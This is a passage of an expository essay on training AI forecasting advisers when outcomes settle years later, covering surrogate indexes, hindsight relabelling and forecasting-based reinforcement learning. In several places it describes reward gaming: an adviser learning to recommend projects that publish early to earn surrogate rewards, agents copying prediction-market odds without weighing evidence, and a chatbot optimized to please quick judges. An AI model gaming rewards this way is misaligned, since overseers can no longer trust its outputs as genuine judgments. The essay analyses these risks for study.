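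The institute compared forecasts with outcomes, so it did not directly test reciprocal scores. But the Olympiad question shows how such scores can fail to penalize a shared error. A superforecaster scored against the specialists' forecast would have done best by answering 8.6% and badly by answering 60%.

The results also make it harder to choose whose forecasts should be the target. The institute found no significant correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-run risk, so choosing forecasters by their short-range records would not favour either side of the argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's position. A reciprocal score on such questions depends heavily on which side supplies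 the median.

### Passing a forecast down a chain

One way to limit shared error is to make sure that the scores eventually depend on a real outcome. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* suggests doing this for AI systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon. In 2026 the funder would ask the adviser what it will forecast in 2027. The 2026 answer would be scored against the 2027 one, the 2027 answer against the 2028 one, and so on. Only the 2030 forecast would wait for the panel. Astral Codex Ten discusses a similar chain of prediction markets for traders who won't tie up their money for decades. Each market pays according to the price in the next one.

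In theory, every forecast in the chain should aim at the final outcome, because if the adviser could foresee a mistake in its later forecasts, it would have a reason to avoid making it. In practice, small errors can accumulate. Suppose each forecast is two percentage points higher than the one it predicts. The 2030 forecast is then two points too high and the 2026 forecast is ten points too high, even though the error at each step is only two points. Arun expects training to reduce this bias by penalising it at every step, but reports no experiment.

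The proposal also assumes that the forecasts don't affect the result, which would be hard to guarantee in research funding. If the funder cancels the battery project because of a pessimistic forecast in 2028, the forecast will come true.

### Judging a random sample

Sometimes a trusted judge is available now but has time for only a few cases. Hanson's historians would therefore examine a random 1% of works. A small online experiment in "amplifying" research tried the same idea with a judge who could answer within weeks.

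The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than the continent did. She spent three minutes on each claim and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take all of them seriously.

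Van Nostrand researched eight claims, chosen at random from the ten, in six hours. The organisers gave her the forecasters' sources and arguments with the probabilities removed. She reached her own conclusions before seeing the full predictions, and changed none of her conclusions afterwards.

There can be more claims than the judge has time to assess if she judges a random sample, but the payment on each judged claim must grow as the fraction she judges shrinks. If she judges 80% of the claims, each payment must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to give the same incentive as judging them all. If she judges 10%, each payment must be ten times as large, and each forecaster's earnings depend more on which claims are selected.

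Nineteen people interested in forecasting, mostly from a mailing list, produced good combined forecasts. Their average score was about what someone would get by giving 70% to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to an event that happens. The organisers later recruited paid crowdworkers for a second run, and they did no better than Van Nostrand's estimates.

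The organisers calculated the return by taking the forecasters' improvement on Van Nostrand's first estimates as a share of her own improvement, then dividing that by the forecasters' cost as a share of hers. The first group cost 120% as much as Van Nostrand, so even matching her whole improvement would have given a return of only 1 / 1.20, or about 83%. Asking her directly would have been cheaper. However, the organisers were mainly testing whether anyone could anticipate her conclusions. Most of the benefit came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been good value.

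The crowdworkers' return was negative because their forecasts gave less probability to the judge's final answers than her own quick estimates had. They were at a disadvantage, as they had less time and didn't know who the judge would be.

The main objection to this measure is that it treats Van Nostrand's conclusions as the truth. A forecaster who knew more economic history than she did would lose points wherever they disagreed, while one who had studied her past reviews might gain. She had also read the forecasters' sources, so some forecasters may have scored well partly by steering her towards their evidence. To check her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later. Her answers hardly changed, which suggests that her judgments were consistent, though not necessarily correct.

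For the research funder, sampling saves expert time but doesn't reveal outcomes any sooner. An expert could spend a week on each of ten randomly chosen recommendations and score the adviser in 2026. This would be a more careful foresight evaluation than a reviewer usually gives, but the expert still wouldn't know what the battery project would produce. Van Nostrand didn't have that problem, because the events she was researching were over.

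### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

When careful judgments are hard to collect, a model might learn to predict them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using a few slow judgments and many quick ones, which are far easier to collect.

The researchers built two datasets from the answers of online volunteers. The first had 18,577 judgments of 2,379 comparisons that called for rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Volunteers gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a final 180 seconds. They could not look anything up. The second dataset had 7,974 judgments of whether 1,769 statements by US politicians and journalists were true. For these, volunteers could search the web and had 30, 90 and 360 seconds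 for the three stages.

The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer. Some used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar people. Others used neural networks. A simpler model, a Bayesian regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and estimated how they changed with time. To imitate a scarcity of slow judgments, Evans and colleagues hid about 97% of them from the algorithms during training.

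The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgments | Estimation, 3% of slow judgments | Politics, all slow judgments | Politics, 3% of slow judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Best collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
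| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

On the estimation questions, the best method reduced the error by 0.040 with all the slow judgments and by 0.026 with 3% of them, so quick judgments preserved about two-thirds of a modest gain. On the political statements, there was little gain even with all the slow judgments.

Evans and colleagues mostly blame their data. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones, which left little to predict. Most volunteers answered only a few questions, so real differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The regression did well although it ignored the question's wording and the person's identity. This means it relied on other people's answers to the same question, and it would have none to use if nobody had answered yet. The researchers also tried language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they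 found these hard to train without overfitting, which is when a model memorises its examples and fails on new ones.

A model that had the correct answers to the estimation questions, and predicted that everyone would be certain of them, had an error of 0.216. This was much worse than always predicting 50%, because the volunteers were often unsure or wrong. An adviser that could foresee exactly how the battery project would turn out would still have to predict how the panel would judge it.

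Language models have since removed the difficulty with wording. A current model is trained on a vast amount of text before it sees any judgments, so it can read an unrated proposal and predict a reviewer's opinion of it. Reward models in RLHF already predict human judgments this way, although mostly quick ones. However, the models that Yusuf tested agreed only weakly with British grant reviewers, though reviewers' scores are noisy and no model can predict the noise.

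A bigger difficulty is that the link between quick and slow judgments can break when an AI system is optimized to please the quick judge. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues rated their chatbot much lower once they knew what they had bought. A model trained on ordinary shops to predict later satisfaction from first impressions would probably have overrated that chatbot. The model's developers would need slow judgments of the chatbot itself to discover the error.

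### Early outcomes as stand-ins

The funder could also track the projects' early results. By 2028 the battery team will have published papers, tested prototypes and perhaps lost staff. A surrogate outcome is an early result like these, used in place of the long-run outcome. Economists combine several surrogate outcomes into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-run outcome.

Suppose the funder wants to know whether a new bonus for early publication leads to more worthwhile projects. It first uses old projects that have both early results and a panel's verdict to estimate how the verdict depends on the early results. It then randomly offers the bonus to some new projects, waits two years for early results from all of them, and uses the earlier estimate to predict their verdicts. The difference between the predicted verdicts for projects with and without the bonus is the estimated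 effect of the bonus.

The method relies on the surrogacy assumption, that the long-run outcome does not depend on the treatment once the early measurements are known. With W for the treatment, S for the early measurements and Y for the verdict, this is

P(Y | S, W = 1) = P(Y | S, W = 0).

Two projects with the same early results must have the same prospects, whether or not they had the bonus. The relationship between early results and verdicts must also be the same for new projects as for old ones.

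The publication bonus could easily violate the surrogacy assumption. Suppose that without the bonus, 40 of 100 projects publish within two years, and the panel later judges 24 of those 40 (60%) worthwhile. It also judges 12 of the other 60 (20%) worthwhile. Now suppose the bonus persuades the teams behind 30 of those 60 projects to publish whatever they have, without changing the research.

| | Without bonus | With bonus, as the index predicts | With bonus, actual |
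|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that publish early | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Worthwhile among them | 24 (60%) | 42 (60%) | 30 (43%) |
| Projects that don't publish early | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Worthwhile among them | 12 (20%) | 6 (20%) | 6 (20%) |
| Total worthwhile | 36 | 48 | 36 |

The index predicts 12 more worthwhile projects, although the true effect is zero. An early paper used to indicate a 60% chance of success, but with the bonus it indicates only 43%. The index can also fall when research improves, as it would if a longer grant let researchers delay publication until they had better results.

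Adding more measurements, such as prototype tests, makes the assumption more plausible because it leaves fewer ways for a policy to affect the verdict without affecting the measurements. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests asking forecasters which early events to watch. An event is useful if its occurrence would change their long-range forecasts a lot and bring them into closer agreement. In the paper's made-up example, forecasters put the chance of very rapid economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. But forecasters may be wrong about which events are informative, as well as about the long-range outcome.

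Training an AI adviser on a surrogate index is more likely to make the assumption fail than paying a single bonus is. If early papers earn reward, the adviser will learn to recommend projects that publish early, even when they do so for reasons unrelated to their value. The funder could detect this by keeping a random share of the adviser's recommendations out of training and comparing their index scores with the panel's verdicts in 2031. Until then, the funder would not know how far the index had drifted from the verdicts.

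## Relabelling past attempts by what they achieved

Hindsight relabelling treats whatever an attempt achieved as the attempt's goal, so it doesn't need anyone's opinion of the decision, whereas a proxy signal depends on such an opinion or a prediction of it.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version, Hindsight Experience Replay. They illustrate it with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this beyond the fact that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it still shows how to hit that spot.

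### The algorithm

The method suits tasks with many possible goals, where the reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal. The policy receives the goal as an input, along with the current state, so one neural network can learn to reach many goals. Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a goal, let the agent attempt it, and record every state and action.
2. Calculate the reward for each action and store the attempt with its original goal.
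3. Pick a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. Recalculate the rewards as if that had been the goal, and store this second version too.
4. Train the network on a random sample of both versions.

The third step is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A puck hit in a certain way goes to the same place wherever the net is. The training algorithm must be able to learn from actions that the agent chose for another purpose, which many algorithms can do. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that relabelling also assumes a known function that maps each state to the goal it achieves. For a puck, that function returns the puck's position.

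### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, and each move flips one bit. The agent has n moves to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives a reward of −1 for each move that leaves the row different from the target, and 0 when the row matches.

Suppose there are four bits, the agent starts at 0000, and the target is 1111. The agent makes the moves below and ends at 1010, so the relabelled version uses 1010 as the goal.

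| Move | State after the move | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, no move looks better than any other, but the new goal lets the algorithm tell them apart. The agent was at 1000 twice. The first time it flipped bit 2, which didn't help, and the second time it flipped bit 3 and reached the new goal. The algorithm can therefore learn that flipping bit 3 was the better choice, instead of copying the whole attempt with its wasted moves. After many such examples, the network can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the goal, which also works for 1111.

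A standard algorithm solved the problem for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. There are 8,192 possible rows of 13 bits and more than a quadrillion of 50 bits, so an untrained agent would practically never hit a 50-bit target by accident.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling but did almost perfectly on all three with it. Relabelling helped even when the target was always in the same place. When the researchers instead rewarded the arm for moving the object closer to the target, it failed at every task, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because the reward penalised it for moving the box the wrong way.

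### When the achieved goal is not obvious

A video of a robot in a kitchen isn't labelled with the instructions the robot has satisfied. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model that understands images and text watch each failed attempt and write an instruction that matched what the robot did. If a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, the attempt is relabelled as a success at "put the tape in the bowl".

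The relabelling builds on a training method that makes several attempts at the same instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, they all score the same and training has no effect. Scoring the group against the new instruction restores some differences between their scores. On a real robot arm, 160 training attempts raised the success rate from 0% to 56% with relabelling, compared with 22% without it. In simulation, relabelling matched the standard method's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts.

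A model asked to describe a video of a robot will usually report some accomplishment, even if the robot's arm only moved by accident. Xu and colleagues therefore let the model answer that the robot accomplished nothing. A separate check of whether each attempt satisfies the new instruction can also return "unsure". The gains shrank when they removed either option. The method still needs a judge, but the judge only has to establish what the robot did, which is much easier than deciding whether a research project was worth the money.

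### Relabelling in language models

For a language model, the instruction serves as the goal. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer reasoning questions and checked the answers against a key. If an answer was wrong, they changed the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so that the output matched the instruction. The model learned to tell the two instructions apart, and in use it was asked only for right answers. It averaged 68% on 12 sets of reasoning problems, compared with 56% when it trained only on its correct answers and 35% when it trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model was small even for its time, so the comparison may not hold for today's models.

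This kind of relabelling needs an answer key, because the new label is a verdict. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) stays closer to the original idea and changes the problem to fit the model's working. For example, a model asked for (3 + 4) × 5 might calculate 3 + 4 = 7 and then 7 + 5 = 12. Its attempt can then be relabelled as a correct solution to (3 + 4) + 5.

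Chain of Hindsight is further from the original, despite its name. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) took pairs of outputs that people had already compared and joined each pair into one text, marking the worse output as bad and the better one as good. They then trained a model to predict the outputs from the marks. In use, they prompt the model with the word "Good". When 75 hired raters compared summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, they preferred this model's summaries 45% of the time on average and those of a model trained with RLHF 31% of the time. The rest were ties.

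Unlike training only on approved examples, the method lets a model learn from bad outputs as well as good ones. But the "hindsight" is only the rater's opinion after reading the output, so the feedback still relies on predicting the output's consequences, as it usually does in RLHF.

### Failed errands as successful ones

Language models now also work as agents that search websites and use software, and their failed attempts often contain competent work. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find a supplier below a certain price. The agent compares seven suppliers correctly, but the best one costs just over the limit. The run fails the original request but would be a good answer to a request to compare the seven.

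Ding collected 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones on WebArena, a benchmark of errands on realistic websites. Software removed runs with serious errors. A language model listed what each remaining run had found and wrote a request that the run would satisfy, and a second model from a different developer had to agree. This produced 2,144 relabelled runs. The table shows how a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then performed on 200 errands not used for training.

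| Training | Errands completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelling with matching requests | 26.5% |

Relabelling added 8.7 percentage points to what the model achieved with successful runs alone. Labelling runs with random requests gave 2.6 of those points, so some of the benefit probably came from having more examples or from other parts of the training procedure. The remaining 6.1 points depended on requests that fitted the runs. Human annotators checked 137 of the accepted relabellings and found 97% valid.

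The gain may be smaller for the much stronger agents of late 2026. When Ding repeated the process with the improved model's own failures, the success rate rose only to 27.9% and then to 28.2%. A better agent fails less often, and its failures are harder to relabel as successes at a different task.

In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) rewrite the actions too. In one of their examples, an agent in a simple grid world fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. The language model writes directions to the star and saves them for later, although the agent never went there. In the grid world, agents using this method earned an average reward 80% higher than a standard agent's. The agent reached the goal with 34 of 40 such sets of directions, and only two of the six failures were due to impossible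 steps. In a simulated office, where the agent had to question colleagues, the method was slightly less accurate than one in which the agent writes itself general notes after each attempt.

Training on invented directions is riskier than training on relabelled runs, because a correctly relabelled run is at least a true account of something that happened. In a grid world, the agent can test a rewritten run within minutes, but a rewritten history of the battery project would be a guess about research nobody did.

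### Lucky outcomes

Even a true account can mislead if the outcome depended on chance. Suppose a laboratory robot has two ways to make any of ten compounds. One of the compounds is the solvent from the battery example. Random mixing makes one of the ten with equal probability, whatever the robot was aiming for. A planned synthesis makes the intended compound 30% of the time and otherwise makes nothing useful. The robot tries each method 100 times, aiming for each compound ten times, and the results match these probabilities exactly. Relabelling then adds a copy of every run that made the solvent, whatever its original aim.

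| | Random mixing | Planned synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of making the solvent | 10% | 30% |
| Successes in the runs that aimed for it | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Relabelled successes | 10 | 3 |
| Success rate in the combined records | 11 of 20 (55%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

The combined records make random mixing look better than a method that is three times as reliable. Under "solvent", they include all ten mixes that made the solvent by luck but only nine of the 90 that made something else, because the other 81 are filed under other compounds. A thousand times as many runs would give the same percentages.

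Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that Hindsight Experience Replay has this bias in general. Their counterexample gives the agent an extra action, a jump to a random place where it stays frozen. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling records the jump as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to jump every time. They compare this to the human tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. They also proved that the bias disappears if the same action in the same state always has the same result and every goal is reachable. This helps explain why the method works well for robot arms, which are fairly predictable.

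One remedy is to count every random mix as an attempt at the solvent, which gives the correct 10 successes in 100. But when there are millions of possible goals, almost every attempt counted this way is a failure, so the agent again has almost no successes to learn from. *USHER* (2022) instead keeps the relabelled successes and adjusts their weight in training to cancel the bias, which improved results in several environments with random outcomes.

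A similar problem affects methods that label each attempt with the reward it earned and then ask the model for a high reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a choice between three actions, which the training data contains equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1. Of the attempts that earned 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third won the gamble. A model that copies them earns, on average,

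(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17,

although it could have had 1 every time.

Although the model loses money on the gamble, this is consistent with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which proves that copying the actions from successful attempts never lowers the success rate, as long as the definition of success stays fixed. The gain is tiny when the available actions succeed about equally often. In the gamble, if success means earning exactly 1, copying raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6, but the model loses money because that is a poor definition of success.

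Chance can also mislead agents that write themselves lessons after each run. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 current models on tasks with two tools, where a log the model could read showed that one tool was clearly more reliable. After the better tool had failed by chance, the model wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model read it before choosing a tool. The fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, were clearly affected, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or no effect. Asking the model writing the lesson to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the overall rate to 7.5%. Lessons from lucky successes had no detectable effect of this kind, so these models seem to overreact to bad luck more than to good luck. Agents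 in ordinary use may not have the full log that these models could read.

### What relabelling can't tell the funder

A robot arm's attempt can be relabelled as soon as it ends, but the battery project is a five-year attempt, and nobody can relabel it by its final result until 2031. Relabelling would therefore save the funder the cost of a panel but very little of the wait for a verdict. The funder also can't correct for luck by looking at a hundred similar projects, because it funded this project only once.

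If the funder relabelled all its old grants anyway, no grant would be labelled a failure, because every project achieved something, even if only a published account of why the idea failed. An adviser trained on this archive might learn which proposals tend to lead to solvents and which to batteries, but not whether to prefer better batteries or cheaper recycling, because the archive would not rank the achievements.

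The robot experiments avoid this difficulty because people had already chosen the goal. Xu and colleagues trained on the tape in the bowl, but they measured success by the instruction the robot was originally given. *MemeMind* (2026), a paper on improving AI search agents, keeps the original question fixed and plans a new search for the answer, instead of what it calls "moving the goal toward a failed process". Moving the goal is harmless when the aim is to teach a skill, but the funder is asking whether the original goal was a good one, and relabelling removes that question from the record.

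## Training models on events and reputations that settle later

A forecasting question keeps its original goal whatever happens afterwards, so it avoids the main weakness of relabelling. Researchers have begun training language models on thousands of such questions about news events.

### The training loop

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a question that will settle by a known date.
2. Freeze the information available to the model at the date of the question.
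3. Have the model attempt the question several times, each time reasoning its way to a probability.
4. Wait for the event, or use an event that has already settled.
5. Have a separate program or person, the resolver, look up the outcome.
6. Score each probability with a proper scoring rule, and adjust the model so that the reasoning behind above-average scores becomes more likely.

The main choice is whether to train on events that have already settled or wait for new ones. Replaying settled events lets a developer train on months of news at once, but the developer must keep the model from seeing anything that happened after the question date. Waiting avoids this problem but limits training to the pace at which news arrives.

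### Replaying seven months of news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) replayed past events using questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They generated each yes-or-no question from news articles published before a certain date. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine the outcomes from later news, and discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. The events settled within days or weeks, and always after the trained model's knowledge cutoff.

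Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It made four attempts at each of 5,120 questions. The reward was the log score, which is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Unlike the Brier score, which is never worse than 1, the log score has no worst value. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0.999 scores −6.9, so they kept all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999.

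They tested the model on another 500 generated questions and on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated February 2025 or later. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
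|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters, but its Brier score before training was 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time. Much of the gain may also come from better calibration rather than a better understanding of events. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained model's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average. Someone who knew the results could have removed those gaps by shifting its forecasts, lowering the Brier score by at least 0.2175², or 0.047, which is about 70% of the improvement from training. A fairer baseline would be the untrained model with a similar correction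 based on earlier questions. The researchers all work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the questions, though they have published the model and the training data.

### Waiting for tomorrow's news

At 8 p.m. each day, the system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent 500 questions that should settle the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The agent has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores the whole attempt without a reward. At 8:30 the next evening, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards, which are negative Brier scores, and updates the model.

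The questions come from 72 websites, which yield about 2,000 candidates a day. A language model removes any that are trivial or can't be settled objectively, and the system then picks 500 that cover a balanced range of topics.

Live training can teach an agent to search for information as well as interpret it. *Future-as-Label* supplies the articles with the question, but a FutureWorld agent chooses what to look for, so the reward also reinforces searches that lead to better forecasts.

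Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's saved version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved as training went on, and calibration error fell. On a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, the trained agents beat their untrained versions and in some cases GPT-5.4 with web search. The experiment did not include an agent trained on replayed events for comparison, so it doesn't show whether live training is worth the wait.

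It also leaves some doubt about what the agents learned. They could visit prediction markets such as Polymarket, and an agent that copies the current odds will earn a good reward without weighing any evidence.

Even with a one-day wait, the system could not find an outcome on time for about 36% of the questions over five days of observation, and it discarded them. At that rate, 500 questions a day for eight days would leave about 2,600 for training. The battery funder could store its adviser's 2026 reasoning in the same way and fill in the reward in 2031, though by then nobody would be using the model that produced the reasoning.

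### Knowledge from after the question date

Leakage happens when information from after the question date reaches the model. The reward then trains the model to recall or look up the answer, and its test scores are weak evidence of its forecasting skill.

The model may have read about the outcome during its original training, so Turtel and colleagues used only events that settled after its knowledge cutoff. A web page may also have changed since the question date. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Amit Levy had models read Wikipedia articles as they stood when the question opened, which made training slower and more expensive. The choice of question can leak information too. Someone looking for questions in last year's news is more likely to ask whether a chief executive will resign if the executive did resign. Generating questions only from articles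 published before the outcome avoids this.

In another experiment, Levy used current Polymarket prices as the training target and gave the models short news summaries written by AI. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of these were in the main experiment, and Levy calculated that they could change the difference between two models' scores by at most 0.04, averaged over all 512 markets. If all four were among the 128 test markets, the limit would be 0.16, still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 that the thesis reports.

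Leakage is much harder to avoid for long-range questions. To practise a five-year forecast that settled in 2026, a model must have no information from after 2021. A model trained on data up to 2025 has information from four of the five years, and a language model from 2021 would be a poor substitute for the adviser the funder wants to train. Replay therefore suits questions that settle within months rather than the funder's five-year question.

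### When software decides what happened

Looking up thousands of outcomes by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how well software does it. The researchers' company, FutureSearch, had AI agents turn news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents rejected those that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, and after removing duplicates the researchers kept 1,499. They generated the questions in autumn 2025, set them to settle by the end of the year, and looked up the answers in January 2026.

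Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. A human expert then settled a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and in the other two cases the software had answered a question it should have cancelled because the necessary data did not exist. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

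The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. The automatic answers were good enough to separate strong forecasters from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 came next with 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179.

Random errors in the answers do little harm to moderate forecasts but discourage confident ones. Suppose the resolver gives the wrong answer to 2% of questions. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the forecast with the best expected reward is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02, or 69.2%. For an event with a true chance of 99%, the best forecast is 97.0%, so a model can't learn to be as confident as it should be.

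Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn to predict them. The Gemini agents tended to accept search-result snippets at face value, and on their own they would not have cancelled any questions. A forecaster trained on their answers might learn to predict what the headlines will suggest. But in both training systems, the resolver never sees the forecasts, so a model can't increase its reward by arguing persuasively for its answer.

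### One roll of a die

Even a perfect resolver reports only one outcome for each question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* illustrates this problem with a fair die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but each roll either is a six or isn't. The table shows the negative Brier score for four forecasts. Higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Reward after a six | Reward after another number | Average reward |
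|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | −0.167 |
| 1/6 | −0.694 | −0.028 | −0.139 |
| 1/2 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −0.833 |

Whatever number a die shows, some wrong forecast scores better than the right one. A model that calls a six impossible beats the right forecast on five rolls out of six. It still does worse on average, because its penalty is 0.306 higher than the right forecast's when a six comes up and only 0.028 lower when any other number does.

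Training therefore has to preserve the sizes of these differences. Both *Future-as-Label* and FutureWorld use the group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same question. The original version also divides the result by the spread of the rewards in the group. With only two attempts, one forecasting 0 and the other 1/6, this division makes every roll count equally. The forecast of 0 scores better on five rolls out of six, so the model learns to be certain. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but leave out the division.

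Levy kept the division and, in a note added in October 2026, said that doing so weakened the thesis's discouraging results on training from outcomes. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. It got about 75% of them right when rewarded for how close it came to the correct answer. In another version, Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for coming close to the result. The model then averaged about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% it reached when rewarded only for the format of its answers. Models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50% to every question. But Turtel and colleagues succeeded with 5,120 questions and a larger model, so models can learn from outcomes when there are enough of them.

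Training in the thesis worked better with market prices as the target, because a price is already a probability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 512 Polymarket questions came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. But a price is only a proxy signal, so a model that matched the market perfectly would repeat the market's mistakes. Also, few research grants have a market.

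If one forecaster answers 70% and another answers 60% to questions whose true chance is 70%, the first forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A developer therefore needs about 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. News sites can supply that many questions in a day, but a research funder might need decades to collect verdicts on 340 grants.

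### Rewarding the reasoning

Researchers can also reward an agent for how it reasons, using a rubric that assigns points for each of several criteria. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, divide an agent's research into stages and score each one without knowing the outcome. The rubric's categories are the agent's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the notes it carries from one stage to the next. Each category has three criteria, and another AI model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each. If the agent invents a fact or makes another serious error, the reward for that stage is −1.

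Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with errors, such as overstated evidence, picked the right outcome about as often as those without. This is an odd argument for the rubric, because it could mean either that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning or that the errors did little harm to the forecasts.

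The training results are more convincing. The researchers started with a 35-billion-parameter model that could already use their note-taking system. Rubric training with one algorithm improved its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. A second algorithm produced smaller gains on both. Without the note-taking system, the first algorithm reduced accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 70% to 65%. These comparisons show that rubric rewards can help, but not whether they work better than outcome rewards.

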